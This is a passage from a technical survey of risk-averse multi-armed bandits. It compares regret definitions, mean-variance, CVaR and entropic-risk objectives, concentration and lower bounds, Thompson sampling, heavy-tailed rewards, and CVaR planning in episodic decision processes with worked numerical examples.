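The definition of regret can also change which arm is best. For example, one arm might be a coin that gives 1 with probability 0.8 and 0 otherwise, while another always gives 0.7. Under CVaR at τ = 1/2, one pull of the coin has a value of 0.6, so the sure arm is better. Over many rounds, good and bad luck partly cancel, so the coin's total has a CVaR of 7.03 after 10 rounds and 76.8 after 100, compared with 7 and 70 for the sure arm. A learner that always takes the sure arm has no gap regret, but its total-reward regret after 100 rounds is at least 6.8. Entropic risk avoids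 this reversal because it is additive over independent rewards.

The right definition of regret depends on who bears the risk. Vakili and Zhao (2016), in *Risk-Averse Multi-Armed Bandit Problems under Mean-Variance Measure*, contrast an investor who dislikes fluctuations in a security's return with someone saving for retirement, who may care only about the final sum. Sequence regret suits the investor, while total-reward regret suits the saver. Zimin and colleagues prefer gap regret because sequence regret can penalise a learner for switching between equally good arms. In a clinical trial where each round is a different patient, that penalty makes sense if unequal outcomes across patients are bad in themselves. Gap regret is the better measure if the concern is the risk each patient faces from the treatment they receive.

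### Mean-variance bandits

Sani and colleagues score an arm by its variance minus ρ times its mean, where lower is better. With the sign reversed, the value is

$$U_i = \rho\mu_i - \sigma_i^2,$$

where $\mu_i$ and $\sigma_i^2$ are the arm's mean and variance. The parameter ρ ≥ 0 is the learner's tolerance for risk. At ρ = 0 only variance counts, and a large ρ brings back the ordinary bandit. Setting ρ = 2/θ gives the same ranking as the mean minus θ/2 times the variance.

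Their main algorithm, MV-LCB, adapts UCB. (The name refers to a lower confidence bound, because they minimise.) For rewards between 0 and 1, it gives an arm that it has pulled s times the score

$$\rho\hat\mu - \hat\sigma^2 + (5+\rho)\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2s}},$$

where $\hat\mu$ and $\hat\sigma^2$ are the mean and variance of that arm's rewards so far, and δ sets the confidence level. It then pulls the arm with the highest score.

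Under gap regret, a pull of arm i costs Δ_i. Under sequence regret it costs more, because rewards vary for two reasons: each arm is random, and the arms have different means. If the learner gives arm i a fraction $p_i$ of its pulls, the variance of the resulting mixture is

$$\sum_i p_i\sigma_i^2 + \sum_i p_i(\mu_i-\bar\mu)^2, \qquad \bar\mu=\sum_i p_i\mu_i.$$

Sani and colleagues call the contribution of the second sum the *exploration risk*. With two arms whose means differ by Γ, a learner that pulls the worse arm τ times out of T has a regret of about

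$$\tau\Delta + \tau\Big(1-\frac{\tau}{T}\Big)\Gamma^2.$$

As long as τ is small compared with T, each such pull therefore adds about Δ + Γ² to the regret. Suppose ρ = 1 and the choice is between the 0.8 coin, worth 0.8 − 0.16 = 0.64, and a sure 0.65. The gap Δ is only 0.01, but the means differ by 0.15, so Γ² adds 0.0225 per pull of the coin, more than twice as much as the gap.

For MV-LCB with δ = 1/T², Sani and colleagues prove a bound on the expected regret whose leading term is

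$$8(5+\rho)^2\,\ln T\,\sum_{i\neq i^*}\Big(\frac{1}{\Delta_i}+\frac{4\Gamma_i^2}{\Delta_i^2}\Big),$$

where i* is the best arm and $\Gamma_i$ is the difference between its mean and that of arm i. In the example, 1/Δ is 100 and 4Γ²/Δ² is 900. This bound applies to a pseudo-regret, computed from the arms' true means and variances. The paper connects it to the regret on the actual rewards only up to a term of order √T, which for large T is far bigger than ln T.

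Vakili and Zhao removed this √T with an exact formula for the expected regret. They proved that the algorithm, which they call MV-UCB, has regret of order log T on the actual rewards when every gap is positive. They also proved a matching lower bound for reward distributions with one unknown parameter. It covers every policy that, on every bandit, pulls each inferior arm at most $T^\alpha$ times on average, for some fixed α < 1. For any constant c < 1 − α and large T, the regret of such a policy is at least about

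$$c\,\ln T\,\sum_{i\neq i^*}\frac{\Delta_i+\Gamma_i^2}{\mathrm{KL}(f_i\|f_{i^*})},$$

where $f_i$ is the reward distribution of arm i. The divergence in the denominator measures how much each pull helps to tell the arms apart, and the numerator is the cost of the pull.

Sani and colleagues show that without a minimum gap, MV-LCB can fail to settle on an arm. For the two constant arms at ρ = 0, both estimated variances are zero, so the score contains only the bonus for rarely pulled arms. The algorithm therefore pulls both arms equally often, and its regret is T/4, which grows in proportion to T.

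A better algorithm avoids linear regret but cannot reach the usual √T. Vakili and Zhao proved that, for every policy and every large T, there is a bandit on which the policy's regret is at least a constant times $T^{2/3}$. Their proof uses two bandits with different best arms and a gap Δ of order $T^{-1/3}$. Telling the two bandits apart takes about 1/Δ² pulls. In the ordinary bandit, each of these pulls adds Δ to the regret, so exploration adds about 1/Δ. Here the means stay a fixed distance apart while Δ shrinks, so each pull adds a constant amount and exploration adds about 1/Δ². Settling on the wrong arm adds ΔT. The amounts 1/Δ² and ΔT are equal when Δ is about $T^{-1/3}$, and both are then about $T^{2/3}$. Over a million rounds, $T^{2/3}$ is 10,000 and √T is 1,000, before constants.

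A policy called MV-DSEE achieves the $T^{2/3}$ rate. It tries all arms in turn during about $T^{2/3}$ scheduled rounds and plays the arm that looks best in the rest. For a fixed bandit, slightly more than log T scheduled rounds are enough. Vakili and Zhao left open whether one policy with a single setting can achieve the best order in both cases.

Gap regret has no exploration risk, and its rates are the usual bandit rates. When an arm's value changes at most L times as fast as its mean and variance, Zimin and colleagues prove a bound with leading term $144L^2\ln T\sum 1/\Delta_i$. Pulls of arms with a gap below ε add at most εT to the regret in total. Choosing ε to balance this against the bound for the other arms gives worst-case regret of order √(KT log T). If the learner instead values the mean minus a multiple of the standard deviation, the bound grows like 1/Δ³, because the square root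 of the variance is very steep near zero.

| Objective | Fixed bandit with positive gaps | Worst case over bandits |
|---|---|---|
| Mean reward | log T | √T |
| Mean-variance, gap regret | log T | at most √(T log T) |
| Mean-variance, sequence regret | log T | $T^{2/3}$ |

Vakili and Zhao's upper and lower bounds match in order, so later work can improve only the constants and the assumptions. For gap regret, *Asymptotic Optimality of Thompson Sampling for Risk-Averse Bandits with Sub-Gaussian Rewards* (Chang, 2026) obtains the best possible constant in front of log T. The method draws random weights for the rewards seen from each arm, applies U to each reweighted sample and pulls the arm with the highest result. The proof works for any continuous U, including mean-variance, but needs reward distributions with bounded density, so it doesn't cover coins.

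### When one arm is the right comparator

Gap regret by definition uses the best single arm as its comparator. Sequence regret uses the best policy for someone who knows every distribution, and that policy may switch arms in response to earlier rewards. Vakili and Zhao illustrate this with two rounds, two Gaussian arms and ρ = 1. Arm 1 has mean 0 and variance 1, so its value is −1. Arm 2 has mean 1 and variance 2.1, so its value is −1.1. Two rewards x and y have a combined value of x + y − (x − y)²/2, where (x − y)²/2 is the sum of their squared deviations from their average.

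Playing arm 1 twice is worth −1 on average. Vakili and Zhao's policy starts with arm 1 and switches to arm 2 if the first reward is at least 0.5, which raises the value above −0.7. Playing arm 2 twice is better, at 2 − 2.1 = −0.1, because over two rounds the mean counts twice and the variance only once. Starting with arm 2 and switching to arm 1 if the first reward is below 0.05 beats playing either arm twice, with a value of about 0.12. Switching helps because, after a low first reward, another reward near zero keeps the sequence steady.

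This advantage stays small. When all gaps are positive and T is large, Vakili and Zhao bound the total advantage of the best policy over the best single arm by a constant. With arbitrarily small gaps, they bound it by a multiple of log T. Comparing the learner with the best single arm instead of the best policy therefore doesn't change the rates in the table.

Cassel and colleagues explain when this holds for other functionals. Over a long run, the distribution of the collected rewards gets close to a mixture of the arms' distributions, with weights equal to the fractions of pulls. This holds for every policy, even one that reacts to its rewards, provided the rewards from each arm settle down to that arm's distribution. If U is continuous on mixtures, the best long-run value is therefore

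$$\max_p\, U\Big(\sum_i p_i F_i\Big),$$

where $F_i$ is the reward distribution of arm i. One arm attains the maximum if U is *quasiconvex* in the distribution, meaning that a mixture is never worth more than its best component. Convexity in the distribution is a stronger property that implies this.

CVaR has the stronger property. In the formula with a maximum over b, each expression $b-\frac1\tau E[(b-X)^+]$ is linear in the distribution of X, and a maximum of linear functions is convex. Shapiro and Li (2026), in *Statistical robustness and time consistency in risk averse optimization*, give the same argument for costs and extend it to weighted averages of CVaRs at different levels. Entropic risk is minus a logarithm of the linear quantity $E[e^{-\beta X}]$, divided by β, and minus the logarithm is convex. For mean-variance,

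$$\rho\mu-\sigma^2=\rho E[X]-E[X^2]+(E[X])^2,$$

and the only nonlinear term is a convex square. In all these cases, choosing an arm at random cannot beat always choosing the best one.

This convexity is consistent with the concavity axiom for risk measures, under which diversification should not hurt, because the axiom concerns averages of payoffs and the learner is mixing probabilities. As *Probabilistic risk aversion for generalized rank-dependent functions* (2022) explains for variance, holding some of each of two risks reduces variability, while throwing a die to choose between two distributions increases it. For two independent coins that each pay 1 with probability 0.8, holding half a share in each gives a variance of 0.08, while flipping a coin to decide which one to play leaves it at 0.16. A bandit learner pulls only one arm per round, so it can randomise between arms but cannot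 hold half of each.

*Are law-invariant risk functions concave on distributions?* (Acciaio and Svindland, 2013) shows that the two properties almost exclude the reverse pattern. Among the usual convex risk measures that depend only on the reward's distribution and satisfy U(0) = 0, the mean is the only one whose value U is concave in the distribution. This is because any gamble with finitely many outcomes is a mixture of sure amounts, so concavity would make it worth at least its mean, while a cautious value is at most the mean.

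Neither property implies the other. Value at Risk fails the concavity axiom, but a single arm is still the right comparator. If each of two arms gives a reward of at most c with probability at least τ, then so does every mixture of them. The mixture's τ-quantile therefore cannot exceed the larger of the two arms' τ-quantiles.

In the other direction, Acciaio and Svindland construct coherent risk measures that are not convex in the distribution when written as values U. A small example shows that mixing can then help. Let

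$$U(X)=\min\Big\{\mathrm{CVaR}_{1/2}(X),\ \tfrac14E[X]+\tfrac34\mathrm{CVaR}_{1/4}(X)\Big\}.$$

This is coherent because the minimum of coherent values is coherent. Arm A gives a reward of 0 or 20 with equal probability. Arm B gives a reward of 0 with probability 1/4 and 8 otherwise.

| Choice | $\mathrm{CVaR}_{1/2}$ | $\tfrac14E+\tfrac34\mathrm{CVaR}_{1/4}$ | U |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arm A | 0 | 2.5 | 0 |
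| Arm B | 4 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Half of the pulls each | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Each arm does badly on one of the two criteria, while the mixture does tolerably on both. Coherence alone therefore doesn't justify using a single-arm comparator, although the standard choices of CVaR and entropic risk do.

Cassel and colleagues wrote in 2018 that they knew of no risk criterion outside the linear, convex and quasiconvex cases. *Risk-sensitive Bandits* (Tatlı, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2025) studies several criteria for which mixtures of arms are optimal, including the Gini deviation, a measure of spread. For an arm that pays 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, the Gini deviation is p(1 − p). If one arm succeeds with probability 0.1 and the other with probability 0.9, each scores 0.09, while an equal mixture scores 0.25. Maximizing this measure favors variable rewards, so the example isn't one of risk aversion.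 *Preference-centric Bandits* (Tatlı, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2025) includes security patrols among its motivating examples, because a predictable route is a weakness. When a mixture is optimal, an algorithm that looks for one best arm has linear regret because it converges to a single arm instead of the mixture.

Even when one arm is the right comparator, gap regret ignores the noise in a finite sequence of rewards. For example, the 0.8 coin has a true CVaR of 0 at τ = 0.2, because failures exactly fill the worst fifth of the distribution. The CVaR of a finite sequence can't be negative, and it is positive whenever fewer than a fifth of the tosses fail. It averages about 0.8/√T. For T = 10,000 rounds, multiplying that average by T gives 80, even though there is only one arm and nothing to learn.

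Cassel and colleagues separate this noise from the cost of learning. They first measure regret by applying U to the mixture of the arms' true distributions, and prove that their algorithm, U-UCB, then has regret of order K log T when the gaps are positive. Measuring regret on the actual rewards instead adds at most a term of order K√(T log(KT)), or K² log(KT) if U is also smooth enough. For CVaR, their condition for this smaller bound is that the distribution function of every mixture of the arms moves away from the level τ at some minimum rate on both sides of the τ-quantile. The 0.8 coin fails this condition at τ = 0.2, because its distribution function stays at 0.2 between 0 and 1.

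Convexity in the distribution also explains why these theorems restrict the rewards. Suppose U is coherent and convex in the distribution, and a fraction ε of the probability moves to a loss of size κ. The new value is at most (1 − ε)U − εκ, which falls without limit as κ grows. Shapiro and Li conclude that an arbitrarily small contamination can change such a risk measure by an arbitrary amount. The same is true of the mean, but not of a quantile. A learner that has never observed the loss can allow for it only by assuming something about the tails, such as that rewards are bounded or that the tails are no heavier than those of a normal distribution.

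### Arms that share an unknown state

The argument against mixing fails for an agent that guards against an unknown state common to several arms. Return to the urn with red and black balls in unknown proportion. One arm bets on red and the other on black, and a winning bet pays 1. Let q be the proportion of red balls, anywhere between 0.3 and 0.7. Each arm has a worst-case mean of 0.3. If the agent bets on red with probability w, its worst-case mean is

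$$\min_{0.3\le q\le0.7}\{wq+(1-w)(1-q)\}=0.5-0.4\,|w-0.5|.$$

This is concave in w and reaches its maximum of 0.5 at w = 1/2, the same fair coin flip that helped with Ellsberg's urn.

If the agent knows that q = 0.7 and bets are valued by CVaR at τ = 1/2, a bet on red is worth 0.4 and a bet on black is worth 0. If the agent bets on red with probability w, it wins with probability 0.3 + 0.4w, and its value is the larger of 0 and 0.8w − 0.4. This value is convex in w. For example, choosing between the two arms by a fair coin flip is worth 0, which is less than their average value of 0.2.

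CVaR also reweights the agent's own coin flip, whereas with the urn nature chooses q but cannot change the odds of the flip. Nature must also choose q before the coin lands. If it could choose afterwards, the worst-case mean would be 0.3 again.

For a shared state of this kind, regret against the best single arm can therefore be misleading. A learner that chooses between the arms with a fair coin in every round has a worst-case mean 0.2 higher than either arm, so its regret would be −0.2 per round. The right comparator is the best randomised policy. If each arm has a separate credal set and the worst distributions for all arms can occur together, the worst-case mean of a mixture is the weighted average of the arms' worst-case means. Randomising then gives no advantage, so the best single arm is a sufficient comparator.

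## Learning the CVaR or entropic value of an arm

For CVaR and entropic risk, the best single arm is the right comparator in the long run. A learner with low gap regret therefore has to find the arm with the highest U using only the rewards it collects. How hard this is depends on how sensitive U is to rare bad outcomes. As before, there are K arms and T rounds, and n is the number of times the learner has pulled a given arm. Rewards lie between 0 and 1 until the discussion of entropic risk.

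### Estimating CVaR from the worst rewards

The natural estimate after n pulls is the CVaR of the empirical distribution, which weights the observed rewards equally. This is the average of the lowest τn rewards. At τ = 0.05, 1,000 pulls give 50 rewards to average, and the other 950 are used only to locate the cutoff for the worst 5%. The error should therefore be about 1/√(τn), like that of an ordinary mean of τn rewards.

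The formula with a maximum over targets b confirms this. At b = 0 the expression b − E[(b−X)⁺]/τ is zero, so at the best b it is at least zero. The mean shortfall E[(b−X)⁺] at that b is therefore at most τb, and hence at most τ. Because the shortfall lies between 0 and 1, its variance is no larger than its mean, so it is also at most τ. The average of n samples then has a standard deviation of at most √(τ/n), and dividing by τ gives 1/√(τn). *Continuity-Free Near-Minimax Leading-Order Regret for CVaR-UCBVI* (Chen, 2026) uses this argument to remove a continuity assumption from a regret bound for Markov decision processes.

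Telling apart two arms whose CVaRs differ by Δ therefore takes about 1/(τΔ²) pulls of each, instead of 1/Δ² for means. The argument that gave a regret of √(KT) for mean rewards gives √(KT/τ) for CVaR. With 10 arms, 10,000 rounds and τ = 0.05, the CVaR regret is about 1,414, compared with 316 for the mean.

Wang and colleagues proved that no algorithm can improve on this rate by more than a constant factor. (They write it as √(AK/τ), for A arms and K rounds.) For every τ below 1/2 and every algorithm, there is a bandit on which the expected regret is at least

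$$\frac{1}{24e}\sqrt{\frac{(K-1)T}{\tau}}.$$

The arms in the proof are coins that pay 1, or 0 when they fail. A coin that fails with probability τ has a CVaR of 0, while one that fails with probability τ − ε has a CVaR of ε/τ. At τ = 0.05, a learner must distinguish a failure rate of 5% from one of 4.75% to detect a CVaR difference of 0.05. The proof requires T to be at least of order K/τ, because with fewer rounds some of the failure rates would be negative. This condition is stronger than the one stated in the theorem.

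### Optimistic scores for CVaR

An upper-confidence-bound algorithm needs a score that rarely falls below an arm's true CVaR and approaches it as n grows. *Optimal Thompson Sampling strategies for support-aware CVaR bandits* (Baudry, Gautron and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes two ways to build such a score.

CVaR-UCB, which Tamkin and colleagues introduced in 2019, builds an optimistic version of an arm's whole reward distribution and computes its CVaR. By the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz (DKW) inequality, the empirical distribution function of n rewards is within ε = √(ln(2/δ)/(2n)) of the true one at every point, with probability at least 1 − δ. The algorithm therefore moves probability ε from the lowest observed rewards to the highest possible reward. This can raise the CVaR by ε/τ, so the error is of order 1/(τ√n), and the regret bound grows with 1/τ instead of 1/√τ.

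The alternative is to add a bonus to the empirical CVaR. In Bernstein-UCB, by Wang and colleagues, the score of an arm simplifies to

$$\widehat{\mathrm{CVaR}}_\tau+\sqrt{\frac{2L}{\tau n}}+\frac{L}{\tau n},\qquad L=\ln\frac{KT}{\delta}.$$

Bernstein's inequality, which takes the variance into account, bounds the error in the mean shortfall at the best target b. No other target matters for optimism, because the empirical CVaR is a maximum over targets and so is at least its value at that one. With probability at least 1 − δ, the regret is at most

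$$4L\sqrt{\frac{KT}{\tau}}+\frac{16KL^2}{\tau},$$

which matches the lower bound up to logarithms. An earlier algorithm, Brown-UCB, has a bonus without the last term. Its proof needs rewards with a continuous distribution, which rules out coins.

The constants are so large that, for 10 arms with τ = δ = 0.05, the bound drops below T, the maximum possible regret, only after about 3.5 million rounds. CVaR-UCB may do better in practice unless τ is close to zero. In the experiments of Baudry and colleagues, it generally beat U-UCB, the bonus-based algorithm of Cassel and colleagues.

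### How many pulls separate two arms

Suppose the CVaRs of two arms differ by 0.05. The learner ranks them correctly if it estimates each to within 0.025. Wang and colleagues prove that for n ≥ 25 ln(2/δ), with probability at least 1 − δ,

$$\big|\widehat{\mathrm{CVaR}}_\tau-\mathrm{CVaR}_\tau\big|\le\sqrt{\frac{3\ln(2/\delta)}{\tau n}}+\frac{15\ln(2/\delta)}{\tau n}.$$

With δ = 0.025 for each arm, both estimates satisfy the error bound with probability at least 95%. The right-hand side then falls to 0.025 when τn is about 26,000. The DKW inequality bounds the error by √(ln(2/δ)/(2n))/τ, which gives a different sample-size requirement.

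| Basis | Pulls per arm, τ = 0.5 | Pulls per arm, τ = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Inequality of Wang and colleagues | 52,000 | 520,000 |
| DKW inequality | 14,000 | 1,400,000 |
| Normal approximation for two coins | 2,200 | 40,000 |

Reducing τ by a factor of 10 multiplies the first requirement by 10 and the second by 100. The first is smaller only when τ is below about 0.13.

The last row is for ranking two coins, which fail with probabilities τ and 0.95τ, correctly with a 95% chance. It is much lower because the two inequalities must hold for every reward distribution between 0 and 1. Some sharper inequalities cannot be used for a bonus. *A Wasserstein distance approach for concentration of empirical risk estimates* (2019) points out that they can involve the density of the rewards near the quantile, which the learner does not know.

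### Why entropic risk can be much harder

To estimate entropic risk, the learner averages e^(−βX) over the n observed rewards, takes the logarithm and divides by −β. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and R, and let M be the true mean of e^(−βX). M is easy to estimate because e^(−βX) lies between e^(−βR) and 1. Hoeffding's inequality, which uses only this range, bounds the error in the estimate of M by (1 − e^(−βR))√(ln(2/δ)/(2n)) with probability at least 1 − δ.

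The logarithm is the difficult step, because its slope at M is 1/M, which can be as large as e^(βR). For R = 1, *Near-Optimal MNL Bandits Under Risk Criteria* (2020), which studies a seller choosing which products to offer, has the corresponding factor e^β/β. Combining the two steps bounds the error in the entropic value by

$$\frac{e^{\beta R}-1}{\beta}\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

As β tends to zero, the first factor tends to R and the bound becomes the usual one for a mean. When βR is large, this factor grows exponentially.

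For example, let R = 1 and β = 10. An arm that always gives a reward of 1 has an entropic value of 1. If it instead gives a reward of 0 once in 10,000 pulls on average, its value falls to 0.88. With probability 0.9, a learner that pulls this arm 1,000 times will never see a reward of 0 and will estimate the arm's value at 1.

Part of the exponential growth is unavoidable. For large n, the standard deviation of the estimate is at most sinh(βR/2)/(β√n), and a coin that fails with probability 1/(1 + e^(βR)) attains this maximum. For large βR, the maximum is about e^(βR/2)/(2β√n), so the number of pulls needed for a given precision grows like e^(βR). The Hoeffding bound gives a growth rate of e^(2βR) instead.

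*Non-stationary Risk-sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives a matching lower bound on regret. For large enough T and R, every policy has a bandit on which its expected regret exceeds

$$\frac{e^{\beta R/2}-1}{\beta}\cdot\frac{\sqrt{KT}}{64e}.$$

That proof uses rare successes and a risk-seeking learner, which is the case β > 0 in the paper's notation. (The sign convention for β varies between papers, as *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Recursive Entropic Risk Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes.) The same calculation with rare failures gives the same rate for a risk-averse learner.

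*Tight Sample Complexity Bounds for Entropic Best Policy Identification* (Essakine and Vernade, 2026) closed a gap of this kind for episodic decision processes. Earlier algorithms needed a number of samples that grew like e^(2βH) for episodes of H steps, while the known lower bound grew only like e^(βH). Essakine and Vernade traced the extra factor to loose inequalities for exponential utilities. Their algorithm needs a number of episodes that grows like e^(βG), where G is the largest total reward an episode can yield, and they proved a lower bound with the same exponential.

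The choice of inequality makes an enormous difference in the bandit as well. The multiplicative Chernoff bound controls the relative error of the sample average M̂. For r between 0 and 1,

$$P\big(|\hat M-M|\ge rM\big)\le 2e^{-r^2nM/3}.$$

The Hoeffding bound requires 17 billion pulls per arm to distinguish two arms whose values differ by 0.05 with 95% probability at R = 1 and β = 10, while the Chernoff bound requires 5.9 million. At β = 1, the Hoeffding bound requires fewer pulls, about 10,000 compared with 59,000.

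The exponential also depends on the learner knowing nothing about the rewards except their range, as *Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2026) notes. If the learner knows that an arm's rewards are Gaussian with mean μ and variance σ², the entropic value is μ − βσ²/2, so it only has to estimate μ and σ², and the error grows at most linearly in β. For such arms, *Thompson Sampling for Gaussian Entropic Risk Bandits* (2021) gives an algorithm whose regret has the best possible constant in front of log T.

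### Thompson sampling

Thompson sampling replaces the bonus with randomness. In each round the learner draws a plausible reward distribution for every arm and pulls the arm whose drawn distribution has the highest value.

Baudry and colleagues adapted this to CVaR in two algorithms. M-CVTS is for arms with a known finite list of possible rewards. It draws the rewards' probabilities from a Dirichlet distribution, a distribution over probability vectors, with parameters equal to the number of times each reward has occurred plus one. For a coin, this means drawing a failure probability p and giving the arm the score max(0, 1 − p/τ). B-CVTS is for continuous rewards with a known upper bound. It adds the upper bound to the list of observed rewards and then, like Chang's later method, reweights the list at random. The added entry sometimes gets a large weight, which keeps the learner from abandoning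 a good arm after a few bad rewards.

Both algorithms achieve the best possible constant for a fixed bandit. Let c* be the highest CVaR among the arms. Any algorithm whose regret grows more slowly than every positive power of T must, for large T, pull an inferior arm i about

$$\frac{\ln T}{\min\{\mathrm{KL}(F_i\|F):\ \mathrm{CVaR}_\tau(F)\ge c^*\}}$$

times or more on average. Here F_i is the arm's reward distribution, and F ranges over the distributions the learner considers possible. The denominator measures how hard it is to mistake the inferior arm for one as good as the best. For the two coins that fail with probabilities τ and 0.95τ, the formula gives about 800 ln T pulls at τ = 0.5 and 14,700 ln T at τ = 0.05. By comparison, the earlier UCB guarantees for CVaR grow like K log T/(τ²Δ), where Δ is the smallest positive gap, and nobody had shown those algorithms to reach the optimal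 constant.

Baudry and colleagues also tested the methods on a crop simulator, where the learner recommends planting dates for maize. Both Thompson sampling algorithms beat the UCB algorithms.

Chang tested the more general method on bounded rewards, with CVaR at τ = 0.75. In 200 simulated runs of 10,000 rounds, its regret stayed close to the theoretical minimum. Risk-LCB, a UCB algorithm for general risk measures, explored far more, in line with its guarantee of order log² T. Unlike UCB algorithms, Chang's method doesn't require a bound on how fast U can change, so its guarantee covers the Sharpe ratio (the mean divided by the standard deviation).

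For Gaussian rewards there is no upper bound to add to the list, so Chang leaves the extra entry out and starts by pulling each arm once. Suppose the learner is maximizing CVaR and the best arm's first reward is well below the CVaR of another arm. Every reweighting of a single reward gives the same low score, while the other arm's scores fall below it ever more rarely as data accumulate. With positive probability the learner never returns to the best arm, which makes expected regret linear in T. The logarithmic bound for this version therefore can't hold for CVaR as stated, although this objection doesn't apply to the bounded version.

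### Heavy-tailed rewards

CVaR is most useful where extreme losses occur, but assuming bounded rewards is often unrealistic in those settings. A weaker assumption is that the losses have a bounded moment of order 1 + λ, with λ between 0 and 1. This means that the loss raised to the power 1 + λ has a mean of at most some known B.

Under this assumption, a loss that occurs with probability 1/n can be as large as (Bn)^(1/(1+λ)). A learner with n samples misses it with probability of about 37%, yet it lowers the CVaR by

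$$\frac{B^{1/(1+\lambda)}}{\tau}\,n^{-\lambda/(1+\lambda)}.$$

*On the Generalization and Robustness in Conditional Value-at-Risk* (Mulumudi, Aminian and colleagues, 2026) proves that this rate is optimal in n and τ, so no estimator can reliably have a smaller error, up to a constant factor. At λ = 1 the error shrinks like 1/√n, but at λ = 1/2 it shrinks like n^(−1/3), so halving the error takes eight times as many samples instead of four. The dependence on τ also worsens from 1/√τ to 1/τ.

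A common remedy is to truncate extreme rewards before computing the empirical CVaR. *Distribution oblivious, risk-aware algorithms for multi-armed bandits with unbounded rewards* (2019) clips them to an interval from −b to b. A small b biases the estimate, while a large b lets single rewards dominate it. The paper's error bound shrinks with n only if b² grows no faster than n. Mulumudi and colleagues truncate at the size of the largest loss that could go unseen. To also handle corrupted data, they split the sample into blocks and take the median of the block estimates. They show that one observation can change which option has the best empirical CVaR, even if the true values are far apart.

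Agrawal, Juneja and Koolen study regret for a weighted sum of mean loss and CVaR in *Regret-Minimization in Risk-Averse Bandits*. They prove a lower bound of the same form as the one for bounded rewards and derive an optimistic algorithm from it. They conjecture that the algorithm is optimal, but the proof depends on an unproved assumption about how often an inferior arm's data are misleading.

### Independent samples and continuity

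All these guarantees depend on the empirical distribution approaching the arm's true distribution. The learner chooses arms in response to past rewards, so the number of samples from each arm is random. Wang and colleagues handle this by imagining that each arm has a tape of T independent rewards, written in advance, and that each pull reads the next cell. If an inequality holds for the first n cells for every n up to T, it holds whatever the learner does.

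Continuity of U turns an accurate distribution into an accurate value. *A Survey of Risk-Aware Multi-Armed Bandits* (2022) treats risk measures that satisfy

$$|U(F)-U(G)|\le C\,W(F,G),$$

where W is the Wasserstein distance, the least average distance that probability must move to turn F into G. CVaR satisfies this with C = 1/τ, and entropic risk on rewards between 0 and R with C = e^(βR). Value at Risk has no such constant. At τ = 0.05, a coin that fails 5.1% of the time has a value of 0, and one that fails 4.9% of the time has a value of 1. As the two failure rates approach 5%, the number of pulls needed to tell the coins apart grows without limit, although the difference in value stays at 1.

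In every case the learner samples from a fixed reference distribution P, which an imprecise bandit may not have. Suppose nature can choose any success rate from 0.6 to 1 and uses 1 for the first 9,000 pulls. The empirical CVaR is then 1 at every τ, but the data don't rule out a success rate of 0.6 from the next pull onwards.

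## Risk of an episode's total reward and the policies to compare with

A bandit learner receives its whole reward from a single pull. In an episodic decision process, the agent acts several times per episode and sees the rewards it has collected so far. An agent that maximises the expected total can ignore these rewards, because they add the same amount to the total whichever action it takes next. It always has an optimal *Markov* policy, which chooses each action from the current state and step alone. A static risk objective applies U once to the total reward, so the rewards collected so far can change which action is best. A regret bound for such an objective is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which policies it compares the learner with.

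### An episode in which past rewards matter

Suppose an episode has two steps. The first gives a reward of 0 or 2 with equal probability, whatever the agent does. The agent then reaches the same state in either case and chooses between a sure 0.4 and a fair gamble on 0 or 1. The objective is CVaR at τ = 3/4. Each plan has four equally likely totals, so its CVaR is the mean of the three lowest.

| After a 0 | After a 2 | Totals | CVaR |
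|---|---|---|---|
| gamble | play safe | 0, 1, 2.4, 2.4 | 1.133 |
| play safe | play safe | 0.4, 0.4, 2.4, 2.4 | 1.067 |
| gamble | gamble | 0, 1, 2, 3 | 1.000 |
| play safe | gamble | 0.4, 0.4, 2, 3 | 0.933 |

The worst three quarters of outcomes include everything that follows a 0, so after a 0 the agent should maximise the mean and take the gamble, whose mean of 0.5 beats the sure 0.4. They include only the worse half of what follows a 2, so after a 2 the agent should maximise the lower outcome and take the sure 0.4, because the gamble could give 0.

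A Markov policy has to treat the two cases alike, so its best option is to always play safe, which gives 1.067. Gambling with some fixed probability doesn't help, because CVaR is convex in the distribution of the total.

Let Π be the comparison class, R(π) the total reward of an episode under policy π, and π_k the policy the learner uses in episode k. The regret over T episodes is

$$\sum_{k=1}^{T}\Big[\max_{\pi\in\Pi}\mathrm{CVaR}_\tau(R(\pi))-\mathrm{CVaR}_\tau(R(\pi_k))\Big].$$

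A learner that soon settles on playing safe has almost no regret if Π contains only Markov policies, but if Π contains every history-dependent policy, it loses 0.067 in every episode, or 667 over 10,000 episodes. A learner can therefore satisfy a √T bound against the smaller class and still have linear regret against the larger one. A √T bound against the larger class also holds against the smaller one, because enlarging Π never lowers the maximum.

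This regret works like gap regret in a bandit, with policies in place of arms. It values each episode separately and adds up the differences. The agent here guards against an unlucky episode. *Worst-Case Bayesian CVaR Regret Bounds for Episodic Markov Decision Processes* (2026) instead applies CVaR to the learner's regret under ordinary expected rewards, which guards against bad luck over the course of learning.

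### Keeping track of a threshold

The number of possible histories grows exponentially with the length of the episode, so a learner can't hope to try out every history-dependent policy. Fortunately, it needs only one extra number. By the formula for CVaR with a maximum over targets b, the best attainable value is

$$\max_b\Big\{b-\frac1\tau\min_\pi E_\pi\big[(b-R)^+\big]\Big\}.$$

The original problem maximises over policies and then over b, and the order of the two maximisations can be swapped. Once b is fixed, the inner problem is to minimise the expected shortfall of the total below b, which is an ordinary expectation. The past affects this shortfall only through how much of the threshold remains to be reached.

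Bäuerle and Ott (2011), in *Markov Decision Processes with Average-Value-at-Risk Criteria*, turned this into an algorithm. They add the remaining threshold to the state and subtract each reward from it as it arrives. (They work with discounted costs, so they also divide by the discount factor at each step.) Let V_h(s, b) be the smallest mean shortfall attainable from step h onwards, in state s with threshold b remaining. Then

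$$V_{H+1}(s,b)=b^+,\qquad V_h(s,b)=\min_a E\big[V_{h+1}(s',\,b-r)\big],$$

where r is the reward for action a and s′ is the next state. Working backwards gives the best action for every state and every remaining threshold. A final search over the starting value of b gives the CVaR and the policy that attains it.

In the example, suppose a threshold c remains at the second step. Playing safe leaves a shortfall of (c − 0.4)⁺, and gambling leaves a mean shortfall of half of c⁺ plus half of (c − 1)⁺. The gamble is better exactly when c is above 0.8. Different starting thresholds therefore lead to different plans:

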